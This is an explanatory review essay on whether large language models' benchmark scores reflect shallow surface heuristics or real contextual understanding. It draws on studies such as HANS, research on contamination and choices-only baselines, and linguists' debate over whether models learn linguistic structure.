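# Shallow heuristics or contextual understanding in large language models: what benchmark results can show

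## Why one score can have two explanations

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, or items, with a scoring rule. One widely used benchmark, MMLU, has about 16,000 multiple-choice items on 57 topics, including anatomy, world history and law. Ananya notes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that claims about machine understanding often rest on benchmark scores, although the field has no agreed definition of machine intelligence or the abilities that go with it.

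A model with a high score may have understood what each item says, or it may have picked the right answer often enough by relying on some feature of the wording. The debate over which explanation is right is older than current models, and much of it is about how people design tests.

### How a model answers a test item

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a longer string follows by multiplication. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, write it as a product over the tokens of the answer. For an answer y of T tokens after a prompt x:

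p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A model's probability for a string is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. None of these exceeds 1, so long strings tend to have tiny probabilities. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the answer has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. The string's likelihood depends on whether it is true, but also on everything else that makes a string common in text.

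A base model has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since text contains many examples of both. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-following model by training it further on examples of good responses and on ratings of responses. A reasoning model has also been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Turning a model's reasoning on or off can change its result. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares Claude with reasoning on and off, using sentences with clauses nested inside one another. At the sixth level of complexity, with reasoning off, Claude answered 80.9% of the easy questions correctly when the sentence described something plausible and 43.0% when it described something implausible. Reasoning added 13.7 points on the plausible sentences and 48.9 on the implausible ones,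 which nearly closed the gap. Gemini and DeepSeek, by contrast, gained more on the plausible sentences.

Benchmarks score models in two ways. The first compares the probabilities a model assigns to given strings. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, used it on base models from the Llama and Mistral families. They put the item and its options into the prompt, computed the negative log-likelihood of each option's letter, and took the letter with the lowest value (the most probable one) as the model's answer. Other benchmarks compare whole sentences instead of letters. This method suits base models because they don't have to write anything, but a string can score highest because its wording is common, so researchers have devised corrections for likelihood. The second method has the model write an answer, then grades it by matching it against a key or having a second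 model judge it. Reasoning models need this method because their answer comes after their reasoning steps.

A low score can also have more than one explanation. The base models that Madaan and colleagues tested did poorly on four of five benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding a single example raised their accuracy sharply. One example is very unlikely to have taught the models English, so the low scores were probably due at least partly to the format of the prompt.

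### Cues, heuristics and understanding

A surface cue is a feature of an item's wording or answer options that can be used to predict the right answer without working out the meaning. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. The word "not" is a cue in this task because it often appears in contradictions in the standard training sets. A shallow heuristic is a rule for choosing answers from surface cues, such as "if the item contains 'not', answer contradiction". It fails when the cue and the meaning point to different answers.

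For the purposes of testing, a model shows contextual understanding if its answers change when the relevant meaning of the text changes and stay the same when only irrelevant features change. All these definitions concern behaviour, so they leave open whether a model has experiences and whether words have "real" meaning for it in some philosophical sense. Someone who denies both can still agree with others on whether a model's answers follow this pattern.

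If two answering rules give the same answer to every item on a test, they get the same score, however different the rules are. If they disagree on d of the n items, their scores can differ by at most d/n. The other n − d items provide no evidence about which of the two rules a model follows, and adding more items like them does not help.

Cues often get into items through the people who write them. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that paid crowd workers, who had to write a sentence that followed from a given one, reused its words to save effort. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call the result a systematic gap. In one inference dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples. Training and test items come from the same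 pool, so both have the gap, and a simple rule that a model learns from the training items will score well on the test items.

Harder tests still have this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on frontier science exams, counts a response as a shortcut if it replaces any essential step of the derivation with search, guessing, recall or unsupported assertion, whether or not the final answer is right.

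### The HANS study

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test from items on which two rules give different answers. They worked with MNLI, a natural language inference benchmark with 392,702 training pairs, and suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It also gives "entailment" when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", although the hypothesis no longer follows. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still cites the study as evidence that models can score well through spurious correlations.

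MNLI scores can hardly reveal whether a model relies on the rule that complete word overlap means entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with complete overlap where this rule gives the right label and 261 where it gives the wrong one. The rule is therefore right in about 89% of the cases where it applies, and its 261 errors make up less than 0.07% of the training set. In an evaluation set of 9,800 items with the same proportions, a model that always followed the rule would get about seven items wrong because of it.

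Their test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), supplies the missing cases. For each of three heuristics, they wrote five sentence templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, because otherwise a model could reject a false hypothesis for being odd.

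The HANS researchers tested four models, and the strongest was BERT, a small model from 2018. They used the smaller of its two main versions. Even the larger version has only 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama model that Madaan and colleagues tested. The researchers trained BERT, which is not a chatbot, to output one of three labels for MNLI's sentence pairs, so it had ample opportunity to learn its answering rule from them.

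| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise of a pair where it fails | Hypothesis | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
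| Constituent | A premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Guessing would give 50% on HANS, but the scores in the last column are far lower, close to what a model would get by answering "entailment" to nearly everything. On pairs that only swap the subject and object, BERT got none right.

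The sentences may just be hard. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, well below the 92% that other researchers had measured for people on MNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the heuristics probably didn't cause their mistakes.

BERT also had the capacity to handle cases where the heuristics fail. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, about 8% more data, its accuracy rose to roughly 100% on all three kinds of these cases. Its MNLI score only went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so anyone looking at MNLI alone would have missed the improvement. Some of the gain may reflect memorised templates. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the added data, BERT coped with some of the omitted types but scored 0% on others.

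Models trained on the same data can diverge in the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

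HANS shows how BERT treated pairs with complete word overlap, but such pairs make up about 0.6% of the MNLI training set. The result doesn't explain BERT's success on the other pairs, so it doesn't show that BERT reached 84% by checking for shared words. Looser cues, such as high but incomplete overlap, might account for more of that success.

These results are dated, but BERT itself has not improved. *UNMASK* (August 2026) retrained it and found average accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on cases where the three heuristics fail.

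Larger models soon did better. RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, got between 76% and 82% of HANS right in *Generalization in NLI* (2021), depending on the training set-up. In 2024 tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 got 100%, 73.5% and 80% right on the cases where each of the three heuristics fails. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-235B on HANS with reasoning off and no worked examples, and the model scored 76.2% overall. This score doesn't show whether the model relied on the heuristics, because half of HANS rewards them. A model could reach 76% by getting everything right on that half and doing little better than chance on the other.

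There is less evidence on newer models, partly because developers had mostly stopped reporting inference benchmarks by 2024, as Madaan and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded, on items that combine several cues, all pointing towards entailment. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 scored 87.9% on items with three cues and 57.1% on items with five, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.3% and 63.4%.

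The drop probably overstates the models' weakness. A third of the five-cue items are labeled "neutral" only because the premise gives a person's name and job but not their sex, while the hypothesis uses "he". A reader who takes "he" to mean the person just mentioned will answer "entailment" and get all of these items wrong, so they can score at most 67%. But the pronoun does not explain why the models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailments.

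### Invariance and sensitivity

The HANS pairs on which the heuristics fail test whether a model's answer changes when the meaning does. Contextual understanding also requires answers to stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, which needs a different test.

An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the answer stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, which should not affect whether a program classifies the tweet as positive or negative. A sensitivity test changes something relevant and checks that the answer changes too. For example, if two questions both ask for the population of England, replacing England with Turkey in one of them should change the answer from "duplicates" to "not duplicates". In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*,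 Niu and Bansal (2018) call the two kinds Should-Not-Change and Should-Change.

Invariance tests and sensitivity tests are each easy to pass for the wrong reason when used alone. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would pass every invariance test, and one that changed its answer after any edit would pass many sensitivity tests. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, describe the corresponding faults as overly stable and overly sensitive behavior.

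Their own experiment shows that one cannot always tell from a test's form which fault it has detected. They added a distracting sentence to a passage without changing the right answer, which made this an invariance test in form. The average score of sixteen reading systems of the time fell from 75% to 36%. The systems had been too stable, because they mistook a sentence that merely shared words with the question for one that answered it.

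Invariance tests are hard to construct because, as Jia and Liang also point out, most edits to a sentence change its meaning. If a synonym is slightly off, a changed answer may be correct. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) rewords items from MMLU and other benchmarks. It tries to preserve their meaning by keeping technical terms and, where the answer is a phrase in a passage, leaving that phrase unchanged.

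Winograd schemas, a sensitivity test dating from 2011, are paired puzzles in which changing one word alters what a pronoun refers to. Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to ten existing datasets. Experts made small edits to test items that usually changed the right answer but kept most of the wording, including any cues it carried. Models from 2020 did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. The researchers also used a stricter measure, which gives credit only when a model answers every version of an item correctly. They acknowledge that this measure can show that a model lacks the right rule for items close to the original, but can't show that it has the rule, because a model that passes may still go wrong on an edit nobody tried.

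## The case that high scores rest on surface regularities

On one view of benchmark results, a language model can earn a high score from statistical patterns in the items, with little grasp of what they say. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, defends a general version of it and concludes that benchmark performance is not a reliable indicator of a model's general cognitive abilities. In outline, the argument runs:

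1. Developers train models to predict text, and the training rewards any regularity that improves the predictions.
2. Benchmark items share regularities with the training text and with one another.
3. A model can reach a high score by exploiting those regularities.
4. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the items.

The strength of a score as evidence depends on how much more probable it is if the model understands the items than if it relies on cues:

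strength of evidence = P(score | understanding) / P(score | surface cues)

If cues alone would produce the same score, the score is about equally likely under both explanations and favours neither, whether or not the model uses the cues. Fodor also makes the stronger claim that models do rely on superficial heuristics and lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. That claim needs evidence of how models arrive at their answers, in addition to evidence that the items can be answered from cues.

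Fodor compares benchmarks to IQ tests. People who practise for an IQ test score higher on it, but their scores then predict their performance on other tasks less well. Developers can fit a model to a benchmark far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a person. Fodor adds that a task that requires intelligence in people, such as chess, may not require it in a machine, so a test's difficulty for people is weak evidence of what it measures in a model.

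### What training on prediction produces

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely models' predictions follow three simple quantities: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a large body of text, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. They took more than 110,000 words from sentences absent from the models' training data. Over 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training assigned each word a probability, and the researchers fitted an equation of this form to each snapshot:

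log p(word | context) ≈ a + b₁ · log(word frequency) + b₂ · log(five-word-sequence probability) + b₃ · (similarity to context)

Early in training, when predictions followed word frequency most closely, the equation accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability, depending on the model. That share then fell, but after the very first steps of training it was always at least half. The models also kept giving common words more probability than the five-word sequences justified.

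These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Any good predictor would show some of this fit, because even someone who understood every sentence would expect common words to turn up more often than rare ones. The models were also base models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and they were predicting words in ordinary sentences rather than answering test items.

The timing also fits poorly with this view. The fit fell most in the largest models late in training, when they were already beginning to outperform smaller models on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues think these models' predictions probably reflect more complex cues by then. The three quantities therefore describe models best when the models still perform poorly on benchmarks.

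### What test items share with training data

Benchmarks often end up in training data soon after publication. Fodor argues that a model can benefit from this without memorising the answers, because example problems also teach it the statistical regularities of the task. One of Fodor's examples is Honghua Zhang and colleagues' 2023 study of BERT, the small model that did badly on HANS. BERT solved logical deduction problems almost perfectly when the researchers sampled the training and test problems in the same way. When they sampled the test problems from the same space by a slightly different method, its accuracy fell, almost to chance on the harder ones. BERT had learned quirks of the sampling method that a person would not notice. Fodor thinks any sample of sufficiently complex problems has such quirks, so nobody can remove them all.

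In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They searched all of the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the data from the first. No single standard method for removing test items from training data caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

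The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short narratives. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and the two halves of the benchmark improved equally. Its score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark of detective stories, stayed flat. They also trained three small models with duplicates added at the rate they estimated for real training data. This raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points compared with training without duplicates.

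The flat score on detective stories is weak evidence that nothing transferred, since Olmo 3 scored near chance on them from the start. Training on duplicates of MBPP, however, raised accuracy on a related coding benchmark from 55% to 67%. The models may have learned more than surface features, because a semantic duplicate has the logic of the test item but not its wording, and training on texts that were merely similar to the items brought no such gain. The study gives good reason to doubt that test items are new to a model, but much less reason to think that models answer them by relying on their wording. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading it as debunking what models can do.

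### How far cues alone can go

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, asked whether a program that plainly lacks the abilities under test could predict the answers anyway. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) They used 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, covering legal, causal, moral and spatial reasoning among other things. For each one they counted the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in every prompt, and in one variant they used measures of readability and vocabulary instead. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight and adds them up, to some of the items and their answers, and tested it on others. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

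κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of correct predictions and P_e is the share expected by chance. If a benchmark has two equally common answers, a κ of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and a κ of 0.6 means 80%. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. They exceeded 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference. They did no better than guessing on several others.

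Each of these benchmarks uses the same answer options, such as "true" and "false", for every item. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied benchmarks whose options vary from item to item. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per item, where guessing gives 10%. It scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

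Much cruder cues also work on TruthfulQA. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) scored 68.9% with a classifier that used six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. The number of negations helped most, although the researchers concede that a negative answer is often appropriate when a question is about a misconception. Results varied widely across the 13 other benchmarks they audited. In HaluEval QA, wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and right ones 2.3, so the classifier could separate them almost perfectly. In PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the features barely helped.

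A score can be above chance and still be far from high, though. Suppose a model gets 90% of MMLU right. Even if that includes all of the 39% that Chandak and colleagues' classifier got right, the model must also have correctly answered 51 of the other 61 items in every hundred, or 84% of them. The cues that the classifier found can't explain those answers. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation requires only 7 correct answers on the other 17 items, fewer than a model would get by guessing. Whether known cues could produce a high score therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

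People who hold this view can reply that a small classifier finds only some of the patterns, as Chandak and colleagues say of their own results. Fodor suggests that large models may use associations too complex for people to understand. That may be true, but it makes the view hard to test until someone identifies the patterns. If a "heuristic" kept giving the right answers however anyone changed the items, it would count as contextual understanding in the behavioural sense.

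### An audit of reasoning benchmarks

Faulty items can also make a benchmark's scores misleading. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) checked every item in three tests of social reasoning. They judged 576 of the 1,954 items in SocialIQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions, to be flawed. Some were duplicates, and others were ambiguous or had implausible answers. ToMi asks where characters in a story think an object is. Its usual scoring requires an exact match, so a model got no credit for naming the right room when the key listed a container in that room. In the third test, FauxPas-EAI, the researchers found faults in four of the 44 stories.

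After researchers removed the flawed items from SocialIQa, the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, rose from 80% to 92%. GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi rose from 70% to 85% after corrections to the benchmark's labels and scoring. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword each remaining SocialIQa item in five ways, and the scores of all five models they tested varied considerably between versions. They conclude that scores on such benchmarks reflect sensitivity to phrasing more than inference from the text.

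The cleaning results don't support the conclusion that high scores rest on surface regularities, because the flaws had, if anything, made the models' original scores too low. The rewording results are more relevant because they come from an invariance test, which checks whether a model's performance changes when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. But the researchers checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, so some of the others may have altered the meaning. The audit tested models ranging from GPT-3 to o1-preview, so it can't show how far current models share the problem.

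### From an available cue to a used one

If a classifier succeeds when given only half of each item, the data contain a cue to the answer. But a different model, given the whole item, may not use that cue, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They test the whole-item model itself by changing part of its input. In natural language inference, for example, they keep the hypothesis and replace the premise with one from an unrelated item. The right answer is then almost always "neutral", so a model that still answers "entailment" or "contradiction" is probably ignoring the premise.

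Across ten datasets, the researchers found that reliance on such cues depended mainly on the data, and that models did not always use the available cues. But one result favours the sceptics. As the researchers added more worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy improved but it became less likely to change its answer after a swap, a weakness that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs that language models use word cues by comparing how well 44 models did on items that the researchers' word-counting classifiers got right and on items the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the items the classifiers got right, but none of the differences was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive, since those items may have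 been easier. They also found that language models' scores were distributed similarly on benchmarks with strong and weak word cues, which would be surprising if the models relied heavily on those cues.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, paired questions that have the same two options but different right answers, such as "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the questions can do no better than chance on such pairs. They tested 12 models, including Llama 2, on 820 questions drawn from six commonsense benchmarks. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original benchmarks, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.9 (1 means identical order). This makes it unlikely that the leading models ranked highly because of the options alone. The models may still have relied on the options to some extent,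 since the order would also hold if they all did so to the same degree.

Even a model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be using more than shallow heuristics. *BenchMarker*, a 2026 toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example in which the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the world.

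*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found both strategies in the written reasoning of newer models. Without seeing the questions, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a benchmark of school science. When models tried to guess the missing question, their guess matched the original in meaning in 83% of the cases where they then chose the right answer, and in 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. A model's written reasoning may not faithfully describe how it reached its answer, although these samples passed several standard checks.

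Fodor also offers indirect evidence that models use surface regularities, drawn from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Human experts beat non-experts by a wider margin on the hardest questions, but models did about as well on those as on the easier ones. Fodor takes this as a sign that models answer differently from people and may rely on superficial heuristics. They plausibly do answer differently, but their method could still be sound.

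### The evidence the view still needs

To show that surface cues explain a model's score, critics need to test that model on items where a specific surface cue and the meaning lead to different answers. HANS did this for BERT. For later models, Fodor relies partly on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models on findings from policy research, some of them counterintuitive. In one well-known experiment, daycare centres began fining parents who picked up their children late, and lateness increased. Models were right about this case only 39% of the time. Across the cases, the researchers found no significant link between accuracy and the original study's citation count. If models were reciting famous results, they should have done better on highly cited studies. The errors seem more likely to come from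 favouring the intuitive answer, a tendency that step-by-step reasoning only partly overcame.

The errors must also be common enough to explain the score. If a model's score drops by only three points when a cue is misleading, the model is using the cue, but most of its success must come from something else. Where critics suspect that training on similar items has inflated a score, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already performs well above chance.

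Reasoning models are the largest gap in Fodor's case. In February 2025, the newest were o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which Fodor acknowledged were too recent for any significant evaluation. His doubts about them were therefore mostly theoretical. He suggested that training on worked steps might just teach a model to imitate steps. Developers have since replaced both models, and only tests on their successors can show whether he was right.

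## The case that current models make real use of context

On the opposing view, current models often answer correctly because they have worked out what the text says, which partly explains their high scores. Proponents can accept that models also use surface cues, but they have to show that cues and recall can't explain everything the models do.

Linguists' dispute over this began with a slightly different question, whether language models learn real linguistic structure and have something to teach linguists. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argued that they do. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries, many of them critical. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) write that today's models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". The word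 "purely" makes this a modest claim, since a model that used heuristics on half of a benchmark's items would still satisfy it.

### The String Statistics Strawman

Futrell and Mahowald think that many of the objections depend on one bad argument, which they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. A language is a formal system that generates sentences from underlying structures.
2. Language models, like the older Markov models, are statistical models trained on strings of words.
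3. Linguists have known since 1957 that statistics about strings can't characterise such a system.
4. Therefore, language models don't model language.

A simple Markov model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of how often those words have occurred together. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Presumably, neither string had ever occurred in English. Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would reject both on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical.

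The reply's main point is that step 4 doesn't follow. Steps 2 and 3 describe what a model learns from and what simple counts can extract from it. They don't establish what a more powerful learner could build from the same material. Children learn to speak from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound.

A model can also work with probabilities and still represent structure. A probabilistic context-free grammar has rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases, and each rule has a probability. One rule might expand a noun phrase into a noun phrase plus a relative clause 10% of the time. To get the probability of a sentence, the grammar multiplies the probabilities of the rules used in each tree that could produce it, and adds up the trees:

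p(sentence) = Σ (over trees) Π (over rules used in the tree) p(rule)

Like a language model, this grammar assigns probabilities to strings, but it computes them from nested phrases.

Verb agreement is a simple test of whether real language models use more than the last few words. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A Markov model that predicts from the previous three words or fewer cannot use "keys". GPT-2, from 2019, gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in all but a few of the cases that Futrell and Mahowald show.

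### Two rules for forming a question

Networks trained from scratch on artificial sentences allow a tighter test, because researchers control all the training data. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. A learner could explain this with a linear rule (move the first auxiliary in the sentence) or a hierarchical rule (move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb). The two rules give the same result for many sentences, but not for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" Researchers train a network only on questions where the rules give the same result, then test it on sentences where the results differ.

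*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) found mixed evidence that earlier networks learned the linear rule of moving the first auxiliary, though Futrell and Mahowald cite it as evidence that they did. The researchers trained 1,200 recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time, using six designs. Networks with three of the designs usually moved the first auxiliary, those with two showed little tendency either way, and those with the sixth moved the main verb's auxiliary much more often. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and found that they tended to follow the linear rule.

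Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, suspected that the training objective was responsible. The earlier studies had penalised a network only for errors in the question it produced. In language modelling, the network must predict the original statement as well. For an example of 21 tokens, in which the question starts at the twelfth, the two penalties are:

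question only: −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 12 to 21

language modelling: −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to 21

A network that followed the linear rule would score 100% on familiar sentence types and 0% on the test sentences. Transformers trained as language models averaged about 75% on the test sentences, and some runs reached 100%. None of the four other objectives matched this on English questions, whatever the size of the network. The closest, which kept the language-model design but counted only errors in the question, reached 60% at best. Recurrent networks also learned the hierarchical rule when trained as language models.

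Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule wins because it belongs to the simplest account of the whole dataset, even though the linear rule is simpler for moving one verb. They compared grammars using Bayes' rule:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

Simpler grammars get a higher prior probability, P(grammar). On the datasets where transformers generalised hierarchically, a hierarchical grammar tended to have the higher total score. In one case where a linear grammar scored higher, the transformers did not generalise hierarchically.

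These results undermine the claim that a network trained on prediction can learn only patterns in strings, but they don't show that a network discards the linear rule once it learns the hierarchical one. The researchers switched off selected parts of a half-trained network that was choosing the right auxiliary 30% of the time. Switching off one set of parts left a smaller network that scored 100% on the test sentences, and switching off another left one that scored 0%, as the linear rule would. They could still find both smaller networks late in training. When they added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, they no longer found a smaller network that followed the linear rule.

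The networks were also tiny, with about 18 million parameters for the question task, and forming a question requires much less than understanding one. A model may correctly identify the subject of a sentence and still judge entailment by word overlap, as BERT did on HANS. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a model can master the form of language without understanding what a text implies.

### What the critics are objecting to

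Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) come close to stating the Strawman in *Large language models are not about natural language*, where they contrast the probabilistic analysis of "flattened" strings with a mental system that generates hierarchical thoughts. But they also make arguments that don't depend on it. Children learn language from far less input than a model needs, with a brain that uses about 20 watts, and they go through stages that have no counterpart in a model's training.

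Critics' most testable argument concerns "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules that no human language has. They cite two studies in which models learned reversed English about as well as ordinary English. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, add that when models struggle with an impossible language, it is because the language is more complex or more random. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote one of the disputed experiments, answer that models found every impossible variant in it harder than English. They also point to a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian.

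Even if the critics are right, this evidence only concerns whether models learn as people do. A program that can learn backwards English may still track what a forwards sentence means. The same limit applies to Resnik's argument in *Are Language Models Models?* (2026) that language models are good tools but doubtful models of human cognition. Resnik imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their minds to work like ours. Their minds might work differently, but their answers could still depend on what a question meant.

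*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports mistakes by o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers gave it 26 prompts. It recognised all 11 ungrammatical sentences in one list but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. When they asked it for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a strange but grammatical one. It also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which has no coherent meaning. This last error is weak evidence on its own, because people often accept such sentences at first too, and the researchers had no human scores for comparison. The failure to write an ungrammatical sentence is harder to excuse, since a list of random words would have been enough.

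### The "glarts" sentence

One of these prompts shows how a test can require more than the ability it is meant to measure. It builds on "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" can also mean "follow". The sentence then means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. The model handled it acceptably. Murphy and colleagues then told the model to pretend that "glart" refers to both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. It is not, because it has one word too many. The model called it grammatical and confused the roles of the words in its explanation.

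To give the intended answer, a model has to do at least four things:

- infer that "glart" can be a verb whose subject does the pleasing and whose object is pleased
- find a clause inside another clause with no "that" to mark it
- keep track of six nearly identical words
- apply linguists' sense of "grammatical", in which a sentence can be baffling and still qualify

If a model did each of these four things correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get all four right only 66% of the time. A wrong answer doesn't show which one failed, and only some of them are part of understanding ordinary English. Futrell and Mahowald say that even they, as professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer.

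Replacing "dog" with an invented word was still a good idea, because a model might have learned the verdict on the "dogs" sentence from a linguistics text. But Murphy and colleagues also added a sixth word, so the comparison can't show which change caused the error. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald report that newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude answered the prompt very well, but the string they quote has five words and isn't the one that o3-mini got wrong.

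Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects to this kind of test. Lupyan's five-year-old uses language well but can't diagram a sentence or explain why one is ungrammatical. This is a good reason not to treat failure on such tasks as proof of incompetence. Models have also improved at these tasks. *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised 2025) found that o1, an early reasoning model, was far better than its predecessors at analysing sentence structure, though Murphy and colleagues dispute this result.

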